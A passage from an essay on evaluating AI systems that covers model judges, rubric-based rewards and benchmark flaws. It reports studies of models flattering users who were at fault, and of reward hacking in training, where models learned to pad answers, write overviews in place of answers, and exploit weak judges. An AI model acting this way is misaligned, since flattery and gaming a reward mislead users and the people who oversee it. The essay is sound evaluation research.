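| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People also trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. A developer choosing between the two versions by any of these ratings would have picked the one that left people less willing to apologise.

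Whether that served them worse depends on whether they owed anyone an apology. In the first experiment, the Reddit users' verdict gives some reason to think they did. In the second, nobody heard the other side, and some participants may well have been right in their quarrel. Both experiments also recorded what people said they were willing to do, which may differ from what they would have done.

The models people use do flatter them. Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models answered that the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. The 2026 version of the paper, published in Science, reports that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It covers three experiments with 2,405 participants.

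An evaluator can test for this kind of flattery with fairly little effort, and without knowing who was right in a quarrel. She describes the quarrel twice, first as one party would tell it and then as the other would, with the same facts in both. If the system tells each of them that the other is entirely to blame, it must be wrong at least once. She can also count how often replies consider the other person's point of view, which the flattering replies did less often in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

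### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Her method also works for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so she would get full marks on a test of these four fractions. It fails for 13/39, where crossing out the threes gives 1/9 instead of 1/3.

Tests that check only the final answer can overrate AI systems because they count lucky guesses as correct, and the problem grows as the questions get harder. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of multiple-choice questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It will score 70%, and one in seven of its right answers will be lucky guesses. On a harder test where it reasons soundly on only 20% of questions, it will score 40%, and half of its right answers will be lucky guesses. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't change these proportions.

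Requiring written proofs removes most of the benefit of guessing. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade leading models' full solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro had done about as well as the best human contestants on competitions that check only a final number.

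Bad reasoning behind right answers explains only part of this gap, because olympiad problems are also harder than those in most competitions with numerical answers. A fairer test would use problems with numerical answers, require a full proof for each, and count how many right answers came with a valid proof.

The best systems closed most of the gap on olympiad problems within months. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write out proofs. These scores are good evidence that the systems could reason soundly about such problems, but a test that checks only answers still can't show whether a particular model reasoned soundly.

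Someone who needs one number may not care how a model got it, but the reasoning matters more if she will use that reasoning again. For example, an answer might correctly advise the woman with the ill father to ask for leave before resigning, but wrongly tell her that the law guarantees it. If her employer agrees to the leave, the answer will score as a success on any measure of the result. If he hesitates, she may insist on a right she doesn't have instead of offering to work shorter hours.

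### How far better measures help

People who favour outcome measures can reply that all these faults belong to particular measures, and that the remedy is a better measure rather than a return to opinion. Developers do replace faulty measures. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of growing contamination (models had seen the problems in training). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

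The reply is most convincing for mathematics. If a model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, so a correct answer reached by a faulty argument will fail. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, but that is usually much easier than checking a long proof, and it requires no opinion about the proof's quality.

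For code, better tests fix part of the problem. A program can check formatting and whether documentation exists, but not whether the documentation would help a newcomer or whether the code will be easy to change next year. Stricter tests also introduce errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write the tests for one particular change, so those tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it audited. When METR had maintainers review changes that had failed the tests, the maintainers found a valid one for just 1 of 27 problems. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing.

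METR addressed this by asking maintainers for a verdict. That brought the measure much closer to what users of the code need, but it replaced an automatic result with expert judgement, which is inconsistent, as the 68% shows. An evaluator could instead record whether a project still uses the code a year later without major repairs. This would measure how easy the code is to maintain, but the result would take a year.

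An evaluator of legal briefs can limit comparisons to briefs written for the same side in the same type of claim. In the invented example at the start of this section, this removes A's lead, since both systems win 76% of the time for employers and 24% for employees. In real cases, it removes only the differences she has recorded, and nobody records how good a client's facts are. Assigning cases to the two systems at random would also balance the quality of the facts, on average, but few clients would agree to it. She could also have both systems write for the same side of an old case and ask several retired judges which brief is more persuasive. This makes the facts identical, but it replaces the outcome measure with expert comparison.

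The obvious fix for flattery is to delay the ratings, and after the GPT-4o update OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a faster version, in which raters see a simulation of the advice's consequences before they rate it. For example, a rater might learn that a product lacked a feature the user had wanted and the system had promised. Models trained on these ratings helped people reach their goals better than models trained on immediate ratings.

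This works well for shopping because the buyer soon finds out that the feature is missing and knows who told her otherwise. But if an AI system talks someone out of apologising to a friend after a quarrel, she may lose the friend, still think six months later that the friend was to blame, and could be very satisfied with the system. Asking both friends, or recording whether they are still in touch, would be a better measure, though it raises privacy problems. Late ratings are also open to outcome bias.

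Some faults take longer to appear than any developer will wait. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* gives the example of engineering calculations that seem fine until the building collapses in the first storm. A record of a thousand buildings surviving a dry summer would not show whether they could withstand a storm, but a competent engineer might find an error in the calculations in an afternoon.

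The reply therefore holds when people can state fully what success is and observe it soon enough. They usually can't state it fully for tacit qualities, so a better outcome measure tends to include somebody's judgement.

### An audit before trusting a result

An evaluator can run most of the following checks in a few days.

1. She tries to predict the result from what was known before anyone produced the output, such as the client's side or the user's savings. If this works well, she compares outputs only within similar cases, or assigns systems to cases at random.
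2. She asks an experienced person what they would look for in a good output, and marks each item that could change the measured result. The unmarked items need a rubric or a comparison.
3. She has an expert read 30 outputs that the measure counts as successes. If 10% of all successes have a serious fault that the expert would recognise, there is a 96% chance that at least one will turn up. Some accepted human work should be in the pile, unlabelled, to show how much good work the expert rejects.
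4. She works out when the harm from a bad output would appear. If that is after the measurement, she measures a sample again later.
5. She writes several outputs that ought to fail, such as a flattering reply to someone who is plainly in the wrong, or a correct answer with a false argument, and checks whether they do.
6. Before anyone sees the numbers, she asks people who have used the system at length to write down their doubts, and agrees with her colleagues which doubts would delay a release.

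A measure that fails one of these checks can still support a narrower claim. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is evidence that a model's code often passes the tests, but not that the code is ready to use. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of advice about leaving work fail the fourth check, because the woman gives hers before she has spoken to her employer or her brother. The ratings can still help a developer find broken answers, since a thumbs-down, as OpenAI notes, usually means something went wrong.

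## Using a language model as the judge

Experts are slow and expensive, so many developers use a model judge, a language model that judges outputs in place of a person. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that in several cases model judges were at least as accurate as non-expert human graders and used less than a thousandth of the time and money.

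A developer who could afford 100 expert comparisons a year can have a language model make 10,000 for every new version of her system, although the extra comparisons don't remove the model's systematic errors.

### Setting up the judge

To have a model judge the advice about leaving work, the developer writes a prompt that contains the woman's request, one or two answers, and instructions for the verdict. The judge scores a single answer, but if there are two, it picks the better one or gives the probability that each is better. The developer can also include a rubric or examples of experts' past verdicts, and can tell the judge to reason before it decides. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the simplest versions, a prompt that tells the judge to think step by step and then say which of two texts is better.

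Tripathi and colleagues found that comparing answers and scoring them separately lead to different biases. When there is only one answer to judge, a developer has to score it on its own.

Dev and colleagues tested five ways to have a model score single answers, using five models and four sets of answers that experts had graded. The simplest was to put the whole rubric in one prompt and ask for a score. The other four were scoring each criterion separately, working through a list of items, having a model write the grading prompt, and using software that revises the prompt automatically. The single prompt did best, reducing the judges' average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Scoring criteria separately was consistently worse than the simpler methods.

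This is surprising, because separate scoring is a standard way to reduce halo effects in people. Perhaps a judge that sees only one criterion lacks the context needed to apply it, which would fit Sadler's point that criteria interact. Revising the prompt automatically also did badly, often because it fitted the prompt too closely to artificial examples. A developer should therefore start with the single prompt and add steps only if they bring the scores closer to those of her own experts. The study measured how well judges reproduce experts' grades, not whether the rubrics captured everything that makes an answer good.

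### Order, length and familiar style

A model judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, a problem that also affected models in *TASTE*. The usual remedy is to ask twice and average. If *p*₁ is the probability that the judge gives to A when A comes first, and *p*₂ is the probability it gives to B when B comes first, then the corrected probability for A is

*p* = ½[*p*₁ + (1 − *p*₂)]

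For example, if the judge gives A 80% when A is first and 40% when B is first, the corrected figure for A is the average, 60%. Averaging cancels a preference for one position but adds no information about which answer is better. A judge that always picks the first answer gives 50% on every pair after averaging, so it helps to report how often the verdict changed with the order.

Length is harder to deal with because extra words are sometimes useful. When Li and colleagues asked models to write a missing section of a research paper without specifying a length, the models often wrote sections two or three times as long as the original, which tended to raise their scores. The team then told the models to stay within about 15% of the original length. A developer who wants to compare content can impose the same limit, but she will no longer learn which system chooses a sensible length by itself.

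Judges may also favour their own writing, or writing that resembles it. In a small feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI system found nothing wrong with its own critique of a paper but called several critiques by human reviewers superficial or inaccurate. Its critique may have been better, but we can't tell from a single case.

To measure this bias, a developer needs human verdicts on the same pairs. Suppose model X, acting as judge, prefers its own answers to model Y's 70% of the time, while Y, acting as judge, prefers X's answers 50% of the time. At least one of them is biased, but the developer can't tell which from these figures alone. If people prefer X's answers 60% of the time, each judge favours itself by 10 points. Using a judge from a third company avoids direct self-preference, though it may still favour the style that most language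 models share.

In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe lists two further problems. Judges struggle to assess answers to questions they could not answer themselves, and some use certain scores too often. If a judge gives nearly every answer 8 out of 10, a developer can have it compare answers instead or define each score. Neither change will help if the judge can't work out whether the woman has a right to leave.

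### Reasons that do not explain the verdict

Most judges write an explanation that reads well, but it may not show how the judge reached its verdict. In Jeong and colleagues' study, when the judge was wrong about a misleading pair, it had usually described the worse answer's faults correctly.

A developer can test whether a judge's stated reason affected its verdict by fixing the stated fault and asking again. Suppose a judge rejects the four-sentence answer about leaving work because it "does not address her finances". The developer adds a sentence about the woman's savings. If the judge still rejects the answer and gives a new reason, the omission probably did not decide the first verdict. One such case could be chance, or the judge may have had several reasons, so the developer can repeat the test on 50 pairs and count how often fixing the stated fault changes the verdict.

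The judge's explanations can still be useful as lists of possible faults. If a list includes misquoting the doctors' prognosis, a person can check the answer for that fault in seconds, whether or not it affected the verdict.

### Judges that preferred models to experts

In September 2026, Li and colleagues at Meta announced a test of whether model judges recognise expert writing. They took high-quality published computer science papers, removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement based on the rest of the paper. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges. Each judge saw each pair of original and replacement sections in both orders.

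The judges preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The team then had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each missing section. The replacement scored higher every time under those rubrics.

Li and colleagues assume that the experts' sections were better and conclude that the judges failed. But no people compared the originals with the replacements, so some replacements may have been better. It is much less plausible that all of them were, and the rubrics suggest a better explanation. They have the same fault as the social worker's rubric. They tended to list the specific claims, methods and results that a section should mention, so a replacement that summarised the whole paper scored well, while the human author lost points for details she had deliberately left to other sections.

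To fix this, the team used the experts' writing to improve the rubrics. One model followed a set of instructions to write rubrics for a set of papers, and a judge used these rubrics to score the original and replacement sections. A second model received the score gaps and the cases where the expert had lost, then rewrote the instructions to increase the expert's lead. The team capped the length of the instructions so that the second model could not just keep adding requirements.

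The first trial used 52 sections from 13 papers, with eight papers for revising the instructions and five for checking them. Over seven rounds, the average score of the human sections in those five papers rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while that of the replacements fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The human sections scored higher from the fourth round on. The revised rubrics, which the team calls expert-aligned, reward a section for serving its own purpose, selecting what matters and being concise. Dev and colleagues found that revising prompts automatically did not help. Meta's team may have had better results because it revised its instructions against real expert work.

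Rubrics selected for favouring human text might only reward signs that a person wrote it. The team told the second model to look for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but it may not have done so. Comparing papers of different quality gives better evidence. Human sections led GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in well-written papers, 0.95 in average ones and 0.37 in weak ones. Rubrics that only detected human authorship should have given similar leads in all three groups. But good writers may also sound less like a language model than weak ones do, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out that the rubrics reward signs of human authorship rather than quality.

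The choice of judge also mattered. With the new rubrics, GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 both preferred the human sections. Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest judge the team compared, still preferred the model's writing to the experts' in two other tests, on stories and Wikipedia articles.

Li and colleagues also trained a model with the new rubrics and compared its writing with the untrained version's in a small blind test. In comparisons using their own papers, they preferred the trained model's sections 16 times out of 18. They preferred its stories 19 times out of 20. If the two versions were equally good, the trained one would win at least 16 of 18 comparisons less than once in a thousand tries.

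The paper's own authors made the 38 judgements, and they knew what sort of improvement to expect. None of the judgements compared a model's text with an expert's, so the check can't show that readers share the new rubrics' preference for experts. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the Meta researcher Jason Weston announced the work by saying "we've solved the AI slop problem", slop being a common name for poor AI-written text. The evidence is too weak to support that claim. It would be a much better test if experts outside Meta made about 100 blind comparisons between original and replacement sections.

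In the story experiment, the judge missed a difference in sentence length. It gave two trained versions of the model the same rubric score, 8.2, although one averaged 27 words per sentence and the other 20. The human authors averaged 17. A short program can count words per sentence exactly, so there is little reason to leave such features to a model judge.

### Human and AI peer reviews

Gary King and Steven Worthington, of Harvard University, compared human and AI reviews of academic papers. They run rapidPeer, which pays academics to review drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. Times Higher Education reports that they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write an equivalent review for each. GPT-5.5 then judged the pairs using rapidPeer's criteria. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs.

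GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 100% of pairs, and the editors preferred it in 87%. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods and theory. King said he had expected the study to justify human reviewing.

If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% means 26 verdicts out of 30. This is fairly strong evidence that these editors liked the AI reviews better, and using a judge from a different company rules out the most direct form of self-preference. But the editors' verdicts do little to validate GPT-5.5 as a judge. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair, and a program that did the same without reading anything would have agreed with the editors just as often. To find out whether GPT-5.5 can recognise a better human review, the team would need many pairs in which editors prefer the human one, and these figures include only about four such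 verdicts.

Musgrave, a political scientist, criticised the study in a newsletter. Neither the editors nor GPT-5.5 saw the papers under review, so they could judge how a review was written but not whether its criticisms were correct. The study also had no test to separate form from substance, although it mentions that AI systems tend to prefer AI-written text. And it rewarded reviews for following a set of criteria, whereas a good human reviewer often picks out the few points that matter most. Musgrave thinks the sample is far too limited to support the conclusion that AI reviews now dominate human ones.

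Not giving the judges the papers is a serious weakness. A reviewer who confidently objects to a sample size of 40 will look perceptive to anyone who doesn't know that the sample was 400. King and Worthington could fix this by giving judges the papers and having them check each criticism. They could test the effect of style by having a model rewrite every human review in its own style, without adding or removing any points, and showing the new versions to other judges. If the rewritten reviews did much better than the originals, the original result would partly reflect style.

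Awkwardly, Musgrave's argument draws on a review of the study by Claude Opus 5.5, which Musgrave found sharp and useful. Musgrave also accepts that the economic case for AI reviews is close to irrefutable, since a carefully prepared human review costs hundreds or thousands of dollars and an AI review costs cents. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether AI reviews should replace human judgement. King and Worthington themselves worry that AI reviews may favour conventional ideas and make research more uniform. A model judge that also favoured conventional ideas would not detect this problem.

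Another way to evaluate reviews is to plant errors in papers and count how many each reviewer finds. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a test of this kind in which Ruslan Rust and colleagues compared language models with human reviewers from a 2008 experiment. The 607 human reviewers read reports of clinical trials with deliberate errors of method and found 27% of the errors. Of the 15 language models given the same kind of task, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, finding 96%, and the worst found more than half.

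The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers, as the researchers acknowledge. Nobody had told the reviewers to list every error, so many may have stopped at the first one that justified rejecting the paper. The test also needs a count of false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything will find every planted error. But it doesn't depend on anyone's preference between two reviews, so a confident style can't raise the score. It covers only errors that someone knew how to plant, so it doesn't measure whether a reviewer can tell if a paper asks an interesting question.

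### Combining several judges

If one model judge is unreliable, a developer can use a jury of several models. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a varied panel of smaller models did better than one large judge and showed less bias towards any one model's writing. The simplest jury averages the judges' probabilities or counts their votes, which gives good and poor judges equal weight.

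The stated probabilities can also contradict one another. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better than B, and B a 90% chance of being better than C. Those are odds of 9 to 1 each, so under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A beating C should be 81 to 1, or about 99%. If the judge gives A only a 60% chance against C, no set of scores fits all three probabilities. The three preferences still agree on the order A, B, C, so in such cases it can be better to keep only the preferences and discard the probabilities.

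*Who can we trust?* proposes weighting the judges by adding a reliability to the Bradley–Terry model for each one. One way to write this is

P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*aₖ*(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*))

where *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores of the two outputs and *aₖ* is the reliability of judge *k*. If *aₖ* is 0, the judge might as well toss a coin. For two outputs whose scores differ by 1, a judge with a reliability of 2 prefers the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with a reliability of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. A computer estimates the scores and the reliabilities together, and gives more weight to judges whose verdicts fit the shared ranking.

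The method requires no human verdicts. On standard test sets for machine-written text, it ranked outputs better than plain averaging did. Its estimates of each judge's reliability closely tracked the judge's consistency, meaning how rarely its preferences formed cycles.

But a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. A judge that always picks the longer answer will never produce a cycle, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. If most of the jury favours long answers, the method will rate those judges as highly reliable and the one that ignores length as unreliable. Weighting therefore helps against erratic judges, but detecting an error that most judges share still requires human verdicts.

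### Checking a judge against people

A developer who wants to know how far to trust a model judge can proceed as follows.

1. She draws a random sample of the pairs that the judge will decide and has experts judge them blind, with several experts per pair if they often disagree.
2. She sets these verdicts aside. She does not use them to write the judge's prompt, to choose examples for it, or to pick among judges, since any of these would make the judge look better than it is.
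3. She runs the judge on the same pairs in both orders.
4. She works out how often the judge is right when the experts prefer A, and separately how often it is right when they prefer B.
5. She uses these two rates to correct the win rate that the judge reports on all the pairs.

Many teams check only whether model judges broadly agree with people. *ProReviewer* (2026) presents a system for writing peer reviews. Five experienced reviewers compared its reviews with those of rival systems on 50 papers, and their preferences largely matched the model judges' results. This agreement supports the overall ranking, but it doesn't show whether the model judges make more mistakes in one direction than the other.

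The direction matters a great deal. Let *t* be the share of pairs in which A is really better, *a* the judge's accuracy on those pairs, and *b* its accuracy on the pairs in which B is better. The judge reports a win for A when it is right about A's wins or wrong about B's, so the reported win rate *r* is

*r* = *at* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*)

Solving for the true win rate gives

*t* = (*r* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

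Suppose the judge picks A in 60% of comparisons. If it is right 80% of the time whether A or B is better, A's true win rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.80 − 1), or about 67%. If it is right on 90% of A's true wins but only 60% of B's, A's true win rate is (0.60 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.60 − 1), or 40%, so B is the better system. The table shows what happens in 100 comparisons.

| Judge's accuracy | A's true wins | True wins the judge gives to A | B's wins the judge wrongly gives to A | Wins reported for A |
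|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in both directions | 67 | 53 | 7 | 60 |
| 90% on A's wins, 60% on B's | 40 | 36 | 24 | 60 |

The second case can easily arise if A writes longer answers and the judge favors length. The judge then rarely misses a win for A but often misses one for B. Its overall accuracy is 72%, which might look good enough to a developer who checked nothing else.

The correction fails when *a* and *b* add up to 1, because the formula then divides by zero. This happens when the judge's verdicts don't depend on which answer is better, so no correction can recover anything from them. For example, a judge that always picks A has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The formula can also give a result below 0% or above 100%, either by chance in a small sample or because the judge's accuracy has changed since the developer measured it.

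The corrected figure is also less precise than it may seem. Suppose humans have judged 200 random pairs, preferring A in 80 and B in 120, and the judge agrees with them on 72 of the 80 and 72 of the 120. The judge also picks A in 60% of 1,000 other pairs. The corrected estimate of A's win rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 27% to 53%. Having the judge decide a million pairs would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's accuracy rates, which are estimated from 200 human verdicts.

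In this example, she would get a better estimate by ignoring the judge. The experts preferred A in 80 of 200 pairs, also 40%, with an interval from 33% to 47%. A statistical method that combines the two kinds of verdict can improve the estimate slightly, but this judge adds at most as much information as about 67 more human verdicts, and a more accurate judge would add more.

A model judge is most useful when the developer can measure its accuracy once and rely on that measurement for many later comparisons. This works only if the judge keeps making the same mistakes at the same rates. If version C writes much shorter answers than version B, the accuracy she measured on A and B may not hold for A and C. She can collect 50 new human verdicts for each major version, and a full new set if the judge's error rates on those 50 no longer match the earlier ones.

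The correction also depends on the experts' verdicts being right. If the experts favour long answers too, the judge will seem accurate when it makes the same mistake. The developer should therefore include some pairs she made herself by taking a good answer and making a copy of it worse, for example by adding three paragraphs of padding, so that she knows which answer is better.

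## Training a model on these judgements

Training a model on a judge's verdicts changes how often the judge is wrong, because the model learns to write whatever the judge overrates. Corrections based on the judge's earlier error rates then stop working.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, and a measure gives each answer a score, called the reward. An algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The whole process repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

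Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1, and its only error is adding 0.2 to the score of answers that end with a confident summary. If one answer in 100 ends this way, the error raises a system's average score by 0.002, which hardly matters for ranking systems. But if the model writes 16 answers to each request during training, about 15% of the groups will contain at least one such answer, which will tend to score near the top of its group. Training makes these summaries more common, so they appear in more groups. Once every answer has one, the average reward is almost 0.2 higher, but the answers are no better.

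Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation when a measure tracks quality at first but stops as training continues. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was probably an example.

### Rewards from preferences

The older way to get a reward starts with pairwise comparisons.

1. The model writes two answers to each of many requests, and raters choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to read a request and an answer and produce a score *r*. Training fits these scores to the raters' choices using the Bradley–Terry model.
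3. The first model writes new answers and learns to increase their scores. The developer usually subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the model is trained to increase

*r* − β ln(π / π₀)

Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the penalty for an answer that has become 1,000 times more likely is about 0.69.

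Unlike a leaderboard, a reward model can score an answer that nobody has compared with another. This makes it useful for training, but its scores become guesses when the answers no longer resemble those the raters saw. Reward models also tend to learn superficial features such as length and formatting, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022 that training against a reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a more trusted "gold" reward model. Other researchers then tried combining several reward models, so that a bad answer would score well only if all of them overrated it. Much recent work uses rubrics instead, partly in the hope that explicit criteria will be harder to exploit.

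### Rewards from a rubric

To train on a rubric, a developer needs one for every request, which usually means having a model write them. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models turn reference answers into rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. The model in training wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In the simplest version, the reward is

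*R* = Σ*ₖ* *wₖsₖ* / Σ*ₖ* *wₖ*

where *wₖ* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *sₖ* is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues word penalties as faults avoided, such as "avoids misinformation", so avoiding a fault earns points. Under this rule the social worker's rubric is worth 46 points, 30 for its positive criteria and 16 for avoiding its two faults. The four-sentence answer gets a reward of 35/46, or 0.76, and the long one gets 27/46, or 0.59.

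Suppose a rubric is worth 20 points and an answer earns 14, for a reward of 0.70. The model then adds a paragraph about paid care, which meets a 2-point criterion and raises the reward to 0.80. If the woman has already said she can't afford paid care, the paragraph makes the answer worse because it pushes the useful advice further down the page. The reward still rises unless another criterion deducts at least 2 points for irrelevant material.

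Giving the criterion a smaller weight may not help, because even a trivial criterion can decide what the model learns when answers are otherwise equal. Most of the studies in this section use GRPO, an algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 15 answers score 0.70 and one scores 0.80 because of an extra paragraph, that answer is 3.9 standard deviations above average. If the paragraph had gained only 0.01, the answer would still be 3.9 standard deviations above average, because the division removes the size of the difference.

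### Gains from rubric rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These gains are over the same model trained on overall scores from a judge that had no rubric. A second experiment compared more kinds of reward and tested the results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

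| What the judge used to give the reward | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics therefore added about 8 points when there was no reference answer and about 4 when there was one. In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. This worked better than using the formula to add up the weights.

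GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and scored the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain this way, since those questions have known answers.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used rubrics to choose between answers. They generated checklists for 130,000 real user requests, had a larger model score two answers to each request, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour the higher-scoring one. Here are the results on two of their five benchmarks: IFEval, which tests requirements that a program can check, such as keywords, and InFoBench, which tests more open-ended instructions.

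| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Larger model as judge, without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Larger model as judge, with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The last two rows are the most informative, because both used the same judge. Without a checklist, training on the judge's verdicts made the model worse. Checklists were the only source of preferences that improved the model on all five benchmarks. However, the Skywork reward model did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation. The checklists' advantage is clearest for requests that state their requirements, where people can write down most of what makes an answer good.

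Reward hacking also appeared early in this project, when some models learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. In response, the team added one criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist. This criterion required the answer to address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material.

### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI studied how much of the gain from rubric rewards is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training.

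Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92% | Stayed at 15–21% |
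| Science, weak judge | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 92% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The 83% agreement rate describes the starting model's answers. It might satisfy a developer who only wants to rank systems, but by the end of training, about two-thirds of the credit the medical model had newly gained was wrong by the panel's standard. That share rose by almost the same amount in larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

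The share could rise just because the model had run out of real improvements, so the panel's scores are better evidence of harm. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The model's HealthBench score also rose, from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score ended at 0.316. By these rubric-based measures, training on the weak judge's verdicts improved the model overall, but the later steps made it worse.

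Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types of failure. The social worker's rubric can illustrate each.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The criterion requires several things and the judge accepts some of them. An answer tells the woman to talk to her brother, but only after she has resigned, and the judge still credits "advises her to talk to her brother about sharing the care before she decides".
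- **Treating something implied as stated (35%).** An answer says that time with her father is precious, and the judge infers that it has used the prognosis of about a year.
- **Imprecise matching (29%).** An answer discusses work-life balance, and the judge credits it with naming a way to keep her job.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Language models also sorted the mistakes, so the percentages are approximate. Splitting compound criteria can make the first type less likely, but it also strengthens Sadler's objection that separate criteria miss how qualities interact.

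### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Even a perfect judge can only apply the rubric it has, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the rubrics themselves. They compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. A panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the answers had changed.

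| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more false claims. The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met slipped from 52% to 50%. This is a correlation, as the team acknowledges. Showing that the imbalance caused the decline would require training another model on the same questions with more weight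 on avoiding faults.

### How good the reference was

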